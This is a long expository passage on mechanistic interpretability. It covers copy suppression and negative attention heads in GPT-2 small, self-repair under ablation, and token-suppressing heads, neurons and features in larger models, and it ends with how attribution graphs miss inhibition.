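McDougall and colleagues measured how attention heads affect the model's confidence. Most heads lower the entropy of the model's output, which means they concentrate probability on fewer tokens. L10H7 raises it more than any other head, and L11H10 and L8H10 also stand out. On a measure that compares the model's probabilities with how often it is right, L10H7 reduces overconfidence while most heads increase it. According to one sentence in the paper, the model becomes underconfident when the head is removed. That would imply the opposite, but it conflicts with the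 paper's own plot and is probably a slip. The researchers note that the head might reduce overconfidence only as a side effect of something else.

Their second theory is about copying specifically. Most words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared, so early heads may learn to copy them indiscriminately, and later heads may then learn to correct this. The proverb is a clear example. The theory also fits the exceptions among function words, because one appearance of "of" barely changes the chance that it will appear again, which leaves little copying to correct. But the other theories can also explain these exceptions, because function words have shorter unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small.

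The third theory is that negative heads may form to cancel a bias created by the shared embedding matrix. When a model embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, the current token's embedding raises that token's own logit, which biases the model toward repeating the token it has just read. The strongest negative heads the researchers found were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's re-creations of GPT-2, all of which share the matrix. But weaker copy suppression also appears in models with separate matrices, so the shared matrix cannot be the whole cause.

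Overconfidence and careless copying are largely compatible explanations for L10H7's behavior. The head can act only on tokens it can attend to, so it cannot correct overconfidence in a word that has not yet appeared. If it is a hedge, it guards against copying. The shared matrix could still explain why GPT-2 small has such a strong and clean example of copy suppression.

The order of events in training would settle the question. If careless copying is the cause, negative heads should appear soon after copying heads do. If the shared matrix is the cause, negative heads should at first attend mostly to the current token. McDougall and colleagues proposed both tests but did not run them. They also point out that a head may form for one reason and later be useful for another.

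### When the name movers are gone

Copy suppression produces a form of self-repair under ablation. If one removes the heads that copy a token, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the token's logit falls by less than expected.

The name task shows how large the overall effect can be. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small. The logit difference between the right name and the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, although these heads directly contribute much of the signal for the right name.

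McDougall and colleagues measured who makes up the difference. For every component after the name movers, they compared its direct contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation. A component's share of the repair is its own change divided by the total change:

share of component c = (after − before) / (sum of all such changes)

A head whose effect on the right answer goes from −2 to −0.5 contributes 1.5 to the repair, even though its effect is still negative. By this measure, L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the repair.

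The mechanism is fairly clear. Normally both heads attend much more to the indirect object than to the subject. When the researchers replaced the name movers' signal with the signal from a prompt with unrelated names, this gap in attention nearly disappeared, falling to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. The heads no longer singled out the indirect object, so they no longer suppressed it in particular.

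Most of the remaining repair comes from the backup heads, which react to the name movers in the opposite way from the negative heads:

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| When name movers copy a name | Attend to it more | Attend to it less |
| Effect of attending to a name | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
| When the name movers are removed | Suppress the name less | Copy the name more |

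The evidence for the first row comes from the weights. McDougall and colleagues took the 141 names that are single tokens and calculated how a name mover's output would change a later head's attention to each one. The copied name typically ranked first for both negative heads. It ranked 136th or lower for three backup heads, L10H2, L10H10 and L11H2.

So the name movers normally inhibit the backup heads' attention to the answer. This is attention inhibition, like that of the S-inhibition heads, whereas the negative heads perform output suppression. Ablating the name movers lifts both the inhibition and the suppression.

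The signal involved includes more than the prediction of the right name. Removing that name's unembedding direction from the name movers' output made little difference to most backup heads. Even for the negative heads, the direction carried slightly less than half of the relevant signal, which is consistent with the difficulty of reconstructing L10H7's attention on ordinary text.

Gong and colleagues confirmed that the backup heads causally affect the output. The heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed. Freezing the backup heads at their original outputs reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57. That is about half of the 1.11 rise, presumably because other components adjusted in turn.

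Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant until the primary heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues disagree with this kind of description, arguing that self-repair is an opposition already present in the intact model, which ablation merely releases. McDougall and colleagues had already found something close to this for the negative heads, so the new claim is that it also applies to backup heads. Five backup heads followed the same linear rule as L10H7, with much shallower slopes, between −0.018 and −0.127. As the name movers' signal weakened, these heads' support for the right name grew steadily, with no sign of switching on suddenly. Gong and colleagues also measured a contribution of 0.57 from the backups in the intact model, which suggests that, as a group, they are never fully dormant.

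### Self-repair in larger models

Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2 and in tasks other than predicting names. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They removed whole attention layers by substituting outputs from other prompts, and found cases where a later attention layer then contributed more to the predicted token. In their examples, removing layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20, while most other attention layers barely changed. They named the effect after the mythical Greek monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, but they note that the model usually compensates only partially.

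DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. Dropout therefore cannot be the cause.

McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lowered the logit of the model's top token. When they removed an attention layer that had been raising that token, these MLP layers lowered it less. The negative heads in the name task behave similarly, but an MLP layer cannot attend to earlier words, so its mechanism must be different.

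Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from selected prompts to general text. They removed single attention heads in several families of models and defined self-repair as the gap between two numbers:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

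Some of this self-repair comes from the rescaling just before the unembedding and involves no later head or neuron. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation increases the scaling by 2%. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which the rescaling raises to 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from small sets of MLP neurons, different for each prompt, that partly erase a head's output and erase less when the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

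Ahmad and colleagues claim that it does. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. They varied the signal in these neurons and measured how 81 later neurons and other directions responded. Of these, 68 responded reliably, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 30% estimate, because replacing a neuron's value with another natural one need not shrink the stream the way deleting a head often does.

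Their result suggests that standing opposition is common but not universal. They chose the 81 directions for writing words related to truth or falsehood, so the 52-to-16 split is weak evidence about models in general. The responses also curved slightly, and joining neighboring measurements predicted the intermediate values more accurately than a straight line did. A linear rule describes how a component responds but doesn't explain why training produced that response. Negative heads, erasure neurons and backup heads may well all follow the rule through three different mechanisms.

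Whole layers can also oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the angle between the vectors that neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open-weight model families, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, random vectors would almost never reach even −0.1. The pattern is absent at the start of training and develops during pretraining. Each layer also adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output, so weakening one layer would also weaken the next layer's correction, much as in self-repair.

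GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so copy suppression in L10H7 is not an instance of it. The corrections also happen on nearly every token, whereas copy suppression depends on a prediction matching a specific earlier word.

### What this does to evidence from ablation

Ablation plainly underestimates the contribution of the three name movers. Removing them lowers the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, or 11%, though removing an important component is usually expected to do a lot of damage. McGrath and colleagues found the same problem across a whole model. For most layers and prompts, removing a layer did less damage than its direct contribution would suggest, and outside the late layers the two measures were poorly correlated. They had expected at least as much damage, since later layers might also depend on the removed layer.

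A small effect under ablation may therefore mean that the component does little or that later components compensate for its loss. One can compare the ablation's effect with the component's direct effect, and also freeze later components at their original outputs to see how much of the result depends on their response to the ablation.

Backup components need a different test, because removing them one at a time from an intact model does little. Removing the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues used this to search for backups by removing a known group first, then ranking every other head by how much more its removal now mattered. Their method scored 0.94, where 1 would mean that every documented backup ranked above every other head and 0.5 would be chance. The best method that used only the intact model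 scored 0.67. On other tasks, the rankings from Gong and colleagues' method correlated only weakly with measured repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

Even mean ablation does not reliably neutralize a head's signal. Ahmad and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. For L9H6, the average value fell outside the range between the two versions in 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9. In those pairs, mean ablation exaggerated the head's signal or more than reversed it. Some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw between tokens could have a similar source, since they replaced each head's output with one from unrelated text.

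Removing L10H7 also affects other suppressors. It leaves the prediction of a copied token stronger in later layers, so L11H10 suppresses that token more and makes up for part of the lost suppression. In a related experiment, McDougall and colleagues blocked later components from reading L10H7's output but left its direct effect on the logits in place. Average loss rose by 0.0016 nats, but by only half as much when L11H10 could still read that output. Without it, L11H10 probably suppressed the same token a second time.

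## Heads, neurons and features that lower likely tokens in larger models

L10H7 is an unusually clear case of output suppression because it is a single head, in a small model, with mostly one function. If language models generally suppress likely tokens, larger ones should do so too, in attention heads or elsewhere.

### Weaker heads in larger models

McDougall and colleagues looked for copy suppression in several larger models. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads to GPT-2 small's 144, they repeated their test of the QK weights on every head, checking whether predicting a token makes the head attend to that token. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three most negative heads on the name task. Copy suppression heads also exist in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, in versions with up to about 6 billion parameters.

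For Llama-2, Meta's 2023 model family, they used ordinary text and kept only the positions where the model's top prediction was a word already in the text, because copy suppression acts only on such predictions. They then measured how much each head changed that word's logit by attending to its earlier occurrence. Some heads lowered it, most clearly L26H28 in the 7-billion-parameter model and L30H24 in the 13-billion-parameter model, but the effects were much weaker than in the smaller models.

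McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the same behavior across more of them. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads. Ten heads that each lower a logit by 0.1 together have the same effect as one head that lowers it by 1, so a larger model could suppress copying just as much even if each head's effect is weak. Weak individual effects make the mechanism harder to study, though, and the researchers say they have no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in these larger models.

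On the name task, the heads in Llama-2 had even smaller effects, and they did not split into a group that raises the right name and a group that lowers it. McDougall and colleagues think Llama-2 solves the task differently, perhaps without attending directly to the indirect object. So Llama-2 has a weaker form of copy suppression on ordinary text, but apparently no negative name movers.

### Heads that lower the wrong name

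The negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a negative head in GPT-2 Medium, L19H1, that attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of the subject's name, which is the wrong answer. This helps the model, so a search for heads that hurt performance would miss L19H1. In path patching, it contributes more to the logit difference than any other head.

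The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small also suppress the subject, but indirectly, by reducing the name movers' attention to it. L19H1 instead suppresses the subject directly in the output. It also receives signals from a mostly different set of heads than the name movers do. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model can control separately where its copying heads and its negative head attend, whereas in GPT-2 small both kinds attend to the indirect object.

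Pythia models seem to work more like GPT-2 Medium. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) analyzed the name task in versions with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that copy suppression heads lower the wrong name. In their explanation, earlier layers already predict both names strongly, and the heads respond by lowering the one that has appeared more often. Lowering predicted words that are already in the text can therefore hurt or help on the same task, depending on which name the heads lower more.

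The evidence from Pythia is weaker than the evidence for L10H7. Tigges and colleagues counted a head as a copy suppressor if the copy-suppression-preserving ablation retained more than 10% of its effect, a low threshold, since many ordinary heads in GPT-2 small exceed 50%. The paper's stated criteria also required that ablating a head reduce the logit difference, which would exclude any head that works against the right name. The finding that these heads help may therefore partly reflect the selection criteria.

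Their study also partly carries out the test that McDougall and colleagues proposed, of whether copy suppression appears soon after copying does. Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model over 300 billion tokens of training, so Tigges and colleagues could follow the heads as they formed. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers appeared between 2 billion and 8 billion tokens, and copy suppression heads appeared over about the same period, though their speed varied between models.

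This timing fits the careless-copying theory. But the researchers tracked only heads in the circuits for their tasks, and the timings overlap, so it is unclear which kind of head came first. Individual heads also changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model's performance on the task held steady.

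### Redirecting the suppressors on another task

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 Medium uses its suppressing heads on a task that doesn't involve names. In the Colored Objects task, the prompt gives one solved example, then describes three items on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. The model always answered with one of these three colors, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

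Of the 32 most important heads in the circuit for this task, 25 also belong to the circuit for the name task. The main difference is that the three inhibition heads and L19H1 no longer help. L19H1 puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which usually means that a head is idle, and typically less than 5% on the colors. The inhibition heads attend to the colors, but not specifically to the wrong ones. Replacing the inhibition heads' output with output from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%.

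The researchers then forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colors, with half of their attention on each.

| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| L19H1 | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new errors. As expected from the name circuit, the mover heads, which copy the colors they attend to, attended less to the wrong colors, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The separate gains of 28.5 and 31.9 points add up to more than the joint gain of 44.1, so output suppression and attention inhibition must fix many of the same errors. One of the inhibition heads, L12H3, does both. It lowers the tokens it attends to and also steers the mover heads.

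The researchers had to know the answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the high accuracy shows that these heads can suppress colors as well as names, but not that the model could direct their attention correctly by itself. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model identifies the object in question too late for the inhibition heads, in layers 12 and 13, to use the information. That would not explain why L19H1 is inactive, because it comes several layers after the heads that gather this information.

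### False statements

L10H7 and L11H10 sometimes help GPT-2 small give true answers. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave the model prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence without its last word, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. It favored the copied word in 96% of cases.

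In the other 4%, the two negative heads contributed heavily to the true answer. They attend to the false word and lower its logit by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, but do little to raise the true answer's logit. They supply about 70% of the total contribution from heads that favor the true answer over the false one. Ablating both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When Ortu and colleagues instead multiplied both heads' attention to the false word by five, the share rose to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

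Copy suppression predicts this result, since "Google" is a copied word. If the prompt had stated the truth, the same mechanism would have made the true answer less likely.

A replication gives the clearest evidence that the heads suppress the falsehood rather than recall the fact. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" This reduced copying so much that, without any intervention, GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 2,158 of 4,329 prompts and the false answer to the other 2,171. Boosting the two heads cut false answers to 175 but raised true answers only to 2,751. On the remaining 1,403 prompts, the model gave some other answer.

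Dotsinski and colleagues also found that the original result depends heavily on the prompts. More than half of the prompts were about cars or computers, where the product's name often includes the company's, as in "Honda Aviator". Boosting the heads made true answers outnumber false ones only in these two categories and in internet and telecoms. The effect also varied with the first word of the prompt. On a corrected set of prompts, boosting raised the share of true answers from 5.0% to 46.2% with "Redefine", from 6.3% to 50.2% with "Validate", and from 1.9% to 30.8% with "Review".

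The approach worked much less well in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favored the false answer, while support for the true one was spread over many heads. They switched off that head and, separately, boosted the two heads that most favored the true answer. Either change raised the share of true answers only slightly, from 15% to at most 22%. The mechanism may be less concentrated in this model, as McDougall and colleagues concluded for Llama-2. The method may also miss part of it. About half of the final logit for each answer appeared only in the last layer, which the researchers could not explain.

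### Forbidden words

Models that follow instructions sometimes have to suppress a word because a user or developer forbids it. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" truthfully in one word, but never to say a particular word. These instructions conflict if the forbidden word is the right answer, "California", but not if it is a wrong one such as "Florida". On average, forbidding the right answer reduced its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one.

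To find which parts were responsible, the researchers split the final residual stream into 1,057 contributions: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. They took a prompt without a conflict and replaced these contributions, one at a time, with those from the matching prompt with a conflict. Replacing the 35 parts with the largest effects together lowered the odds of the right answer as much as replacing all of them. A thousandfold drop in odds is a drop of about 6.9 in the logit. Divided equally among the 35 parts, that is about 0.2 each, much less than the drop of about 1 that L10H7 alone produces when the prompt contains a falsehood.

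The versions with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters needed 36 and 34 parts. So, at least on this task, suppression did not keep spreading out in larger versions of Llama-2, although it is more spread out in Llama-2 than in GPT-2 small.

Of the 35 parts, 28 are attention heads, and the strongest of them resemble negative heads. The top ten give the forbidden word an average of 19.6% of their attention, compared with 0.9% for the model's other heads, and their OV circuits tend to lower whatever token they attend to. They also attend more to the forbidden word when it is the right answer, much as L10H7 attends most to words that are both in the text and predicted. But attention to the forbidden word varies widely within the group. L18H9, the most important head, gives it 57%, while another head among the top dozen gives it 0.04%. The researchers could not fully work out what determines where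 even one of these heads attends.

The heads can suppress a word that the prompt does not forbid. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. Describing the model in the instructions as an assistant "from California" cut this to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Replacing the output of just the top suppressing head with its output from the original prompt brought "California" back to first place, at 37.3%.

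*Forbidden Facts* presents this as a sign that the model relies on faulty heuristics. Copy suppression would also explain it, because "California" was now both in the text and the model's leading prediction. Instruction training may have built on heads that already suppressed copies. Nobody has tested this, but one could check whether the same heads suppress copied words in the base Llama-2 model, before chat training.

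### Neurons that lower tokens or flatten the distribution

The other seven of the 35 parts are MLP layers, which depend on what attention heads have already brought to the last position. Studies of individual neurons suggest several ways an MLP layer could lower a token's logit.

The simplest of these components is the suppression neuron. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see how it affects every token's logit. Some neurons have little effect on most of the vocabulary but strongly raise the logits of a small set of related tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of such a set. Neurons that raise logits become common after the middle of the network, but suppression neurons are more common in the final layers.

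Like negative heads, these neurons often lower the correct token. Gurnee and colleagues found that a suppression neuron was more active when the next token belonged to the set it lowers. They guess that such neurons respond when a token from the set is plausible but not certain. This is output suppression, but a neuron always lowers the same set, while a copy suppression head like L10H7 can lower almost any word in the vocabulary because it reads the word from the text.

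Entropy neurons lower the model's confidence without writing against any token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found them in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They have large output vectors, but these point mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores, so direct logit attribution shows very little. Their effect comes from the rescaling just before the unembedding:

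logits = unembedding × (final vector / scale)

An entropy neuron makes the final vector longer, which increases the scale and shrinks all the gaps between logits. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the top token a probability of 84%. If the scale grows by half, the logits become 2, 0.67 and 0, and the probability falls to 71%, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

Stolfo and colleagues also studied token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency. These neurons can shift the prediction toward or away from overall token frequencies, which are a reasonable fallback when the model has little other information.

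These neurons suggest that models can hedge in several ways. An entropy neuron reduces confidence in whatever the model predicts, a suppression neuron makes a fixed set of tokens less likely, and a negative head does the same to words already in the text. Both kinds of neuron can act on predictions that L10H7 cannot affect. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons also reduce confidence when the model copies by continuing a repeated sequence, where negative heads are active too.

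### Confidence reduction features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The largest model in this section is Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) observed features in its late layers that become active just before a particular token and lower that token's logit. They call these confidence reduction features.

For example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate features that raise the logit of "Austin". Other features in late layers lower that logit. Late-layer features also lower the logit of "rabbit" at the end of a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model still produces both words, just as GPT-2 small usually still answers "Mary" despite its negative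 name movers.

Like negative heads, these features act late in the network against outputs that earlier parts have made likely. But they cannot work by copy suppression as L10H7 performs it, because that requires attending to an earlier occurrence of the predicted word, and neither "Austin" nor "rabbit" appears earlier in the prompt. The features stand in for the computations of MLP layers, and their closest counterparts in smaller models are suppression neurons.

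If the features share a purpose with negative heads, it is more likely general hedging than the correction of careless copying, because a model can also be overconfident about a fact it recalls or a rhyme it has planned. However, Lindsey and colleagues are uncertain what the features are for, and there are other possible explanations. For example, the features belong to an auxiliary model, which might represent a moderate push toward "Austin" as a strong push in one feature and a weaker opposing push in another, even if no part of Haiku hedges.

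The examples are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Because they trace features rather than individual heads, their results don't show whether Haiku also has negative heads.

Calibration is a property of many predictions, so no single prompt can show that a component improves it. A test on Haiku comparable to the one for L10H7 would switch off the confidence reduction features across a large sample of ordinary text. If these features are a hedge, the model should become overconfident and its average loss should rise.

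## How attribution graphs show inhibition and what they miss

Attribution graphs revealed the confidence reduction features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs can easily show a feature lowering the logit of "Austin", because the feature is active and the logit is always present. They are much worse at showing one feature switching off another, because they leave out inactive features.

### Building a graph

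Ameisen and colleagues start from a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary model that imitates all of a model's MLP layers at once. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with the largest transcoder they built for it, which has 10 million features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts.

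Studying a single prompt requires a closer match to the original model, so researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and position. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scales that normalize the residual stream at their values in the original model on that prompt. The resulting model has exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt, and its only remaining nonlinear step is each feature's threshold.

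An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t then has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation, and w(s→t) measures how well the source's output, after passing through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, matches the direction the target reads. The target activates only if the sum of its incoming edges exceeds its threshold. Activations are never negative, so an edge is inhibitory when w is negative. Because w depends partly on where the heads attend, one feature can inhibit another on one prompt and not affect it on a different prompt.

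Edges also run to the logits, and a negative edge to a logit means output suppression. For example, the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In the graph for this prompt, features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Their pruning algorithm ranks edges by absolute size, so it is as likely to keep a strong inhibitory edge as a strong excitatory one.

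### The missing target

Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 1 and three active inputs:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1.5 | 2 | +3 |
| Feature B | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| Inhibitor | 3 | −2 | −6 |

The edges sum to −1, which is below the threshold, so the target stays off. Without the inhibitor, the sum would be 5 and the target would be active. But the graph contains only active features, so it omits the target and all three edges. The inhibitor may still appear because it affects something else, but the graph doesn't show that it switched the target off.

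If the inhibitor's activation were 1 instead of 3, its edge would be −2 and the target would be active at 3, so the graph would include both the target and the inhibitory edge. The graph shows inhibition only when it weakens a feature without switching it off. Counting the inhibitory edges in published graphs would therefore underestimate feature inhibition, because the count would miss the most effective cases.

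This matters whenever a model's answer depends on a feature being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of Haiku, in which features for familiar entities suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why Haiku made up an answer requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

### Finding features that are off

Nearly all of a transcoder's features are off on any given prompt, most of them because nothing in the prompt activates them. It is hard to find the few that would have been on without an inhibitor.

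Ameisen and colleagues' main method is to compare two prompts that differ only in what might cause the inhibition. Any feature active on at least one prompt is a candidate. This reduces millions of features to a list that a person can read, but the comparison alone doesn't show why a candidate is off. In the example above, the target might be off on the first prompt because the inhibitor contributes −6, or because features A and B are inactive there and contribute nothing.

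To tell whether an inactive feature was inhibited or just had no input activating it, one can add it to the graph by hand and calculate its incoming edges. A large negative edge indicates inhibition if the positive edges would have exceeded the threshold without it. A lack of positive edges indicates that nothing was activating the feature. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, this method requires one to already suspect a particular feature, whereas much of the appeal of attribution graphs is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody was looking for.

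They also suggest an approach that needs no prior suspicion: ablating active features and looking for inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from being active. This search would find the target in the example, since removing the inhibitor brings its input to 5. But it would miss any feature that a second inhibitor would keep inactive. If two features each contributed −6, the target's input would be −7, and removing either one would raise it only to −1, still below the threshold. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show that such redundancy does occur in language models, at least among attention heads.

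### Why co-occurrence filters discard inhibition

Researchers can try to avoid the problem by reading the connections directly from the transcoder's weights instead of from individual prompts. For the part of a connection that doesn't pass through attention, the weight between two features is the same on every prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

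They filtered out the interference using data on which features are active together. One version of the filter multiplies the raw weight V between source i and target j by a ratio of averages over many texts:

filtered weight = V × average(aᵢ · aⱼ) / average(aⱼ)

This made the list for the game feature much easier to interpret. But the filter keeps an inhibitory connection only if the inhibitor sometimes fails to switch its target off. If it always succeeds, the two features are never active together, so aᵢ · aⱼ is always zero and the filtered weight is zero however large V is.

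A sample of 1,000 features from the 18-layer model suggests this problem may be common. Ameisen and colleagues compared all of these features' weights with the weights between pairs that were active together at least once in about 150 million tokens. Large negative weights were more common in the full set. Perfect inhibition would produce this pattern, but so would interference between unrelated features. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the target would have been active without the source, which co-occurrence data can't show.

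### Dogs and cats in an image model

The most direct test so far of tracing inputs to a feature that may be inactive used an image model. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image from a text prompt in four steps. In the layers they studied, the model processes the prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information only through attention. They trained a transcoder for each stream in 16 layers.

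Their graphs explain a target feature's preactivation, its total input before the threshold. This total equals a constant plus the contributions of all the sources, and it exists whether or not the feature is active. For the target in the earlier example, the method would return +3, +2 and −6 even though the feature is off.

In the graph of an image feature for cats, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that was most active on the word "dog" and had many negative edges. They hypothesized that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. To test this, they multiplied the activations of chosen features by a negative number while generating images for 12 scenes, with three random seeds each. Annotators then labeled the images without knowing which change had produced them.

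| Features changed on dog prompts | Multiplier | Images with a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | −60 | 0 of 36 |
| Dog features | −60 | 1 of 36 |
| Both | −30 for the suppressor, −20 for the dog features | 13 of 36 |

Changing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 of the 36 images but almost never produced a cat. Cats were common only when the researchers also changed the suppressor. As Mazur and colleagues acknowledge, the combined test also used different multipliers, so it doesn't isolate the suppressor's effect.

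The negative multipliers are a bigger problem for the claim about inhibition. If the suppressor normally contributes −1 to a cat feature, multiplying its activation by −30 makes that contribution +30. Besides removing the inhibition, this pushes the cat feature up 30 times as hard as the suppressor normally pushes it down. The result supports the graph's sign for the connection, but not the claim that this inhibition is what normally keeps cats out. Setting the suppressor to zero would test that claim better.

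Inhibition can also be too weak to switch off its target. When prompted for "a white stop sign", FLUX often draws a red one. In the graph of an image feature for red, text features for "white" contribute negatively, but features on the words "stop sign" contribute positively and outweigh them. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature and three of its positive sources on this prompt and two others with unusual colors. For each prompt, at least 26 of 30 images then had the requested color. This confirms that the positive sources matter, but the researchers did not test the inhibition from "white" separately.

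Tracing the preactivation explains an inactive feature only after someone has chosen it, and the 32 transcoders have about 1.6 million features in total. Mazur and colleagues found features to trace by inspecting roughly 2,000 of them and by contrasting prompts, much as Ameisen and colleagues do for language models.

### What frozen attention hides

The original graphs freeze attention, so they also miss attention inhibition, even when every feature involved is active. In such a graph for the name task in GPT-2 small, "Mary" would have a strong edge to its own logit through the name movers. The edge from "John" would be weak because the S-inhibition heads have drawn attention away from that name, but the graph would not show why. For the proverb "All's fair in love and", the graph would include the negative path from the earlier "love" through L10H7 to the logit of "love", but not the prediction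 that made the head attend there.

Even that negative path could be hard to see, because each edge sums the effects of all the attention heads that connect its two ends. If L10H7 contributes −1 and the other heads contribute +2, the graph shows a single edge of +1, so the suppression looks like weaker copying.

Ameisen and colleagues found that in many cases their graphs were "essentially useless" because they don't explain why the model attends to particular words. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The researchers' usual tests can't show this either, because they keep attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do.

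### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Four months later, members of the same team at Anthropic extended the graphs to attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of what the head reads at two positions. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

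score = Σ aᵢ × bⱼ × mᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the attending position, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the position being considered, and mᵢⱼ is how well the head's QK circuit matches the two features. A negative term lowers the score. For example, activations of 2 and 1.5 with a match of −1 contribute −3.

The researchers also split each edge into the contributions of individual heads, which they call head loadings. A copying head's +2 and a suppressing head's −1 would then appear separately. To make this practical, they replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that an edge never passes through more than one layer of attention. But with this change, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the resulting edges may hold only for inputs very close to the original prompt.

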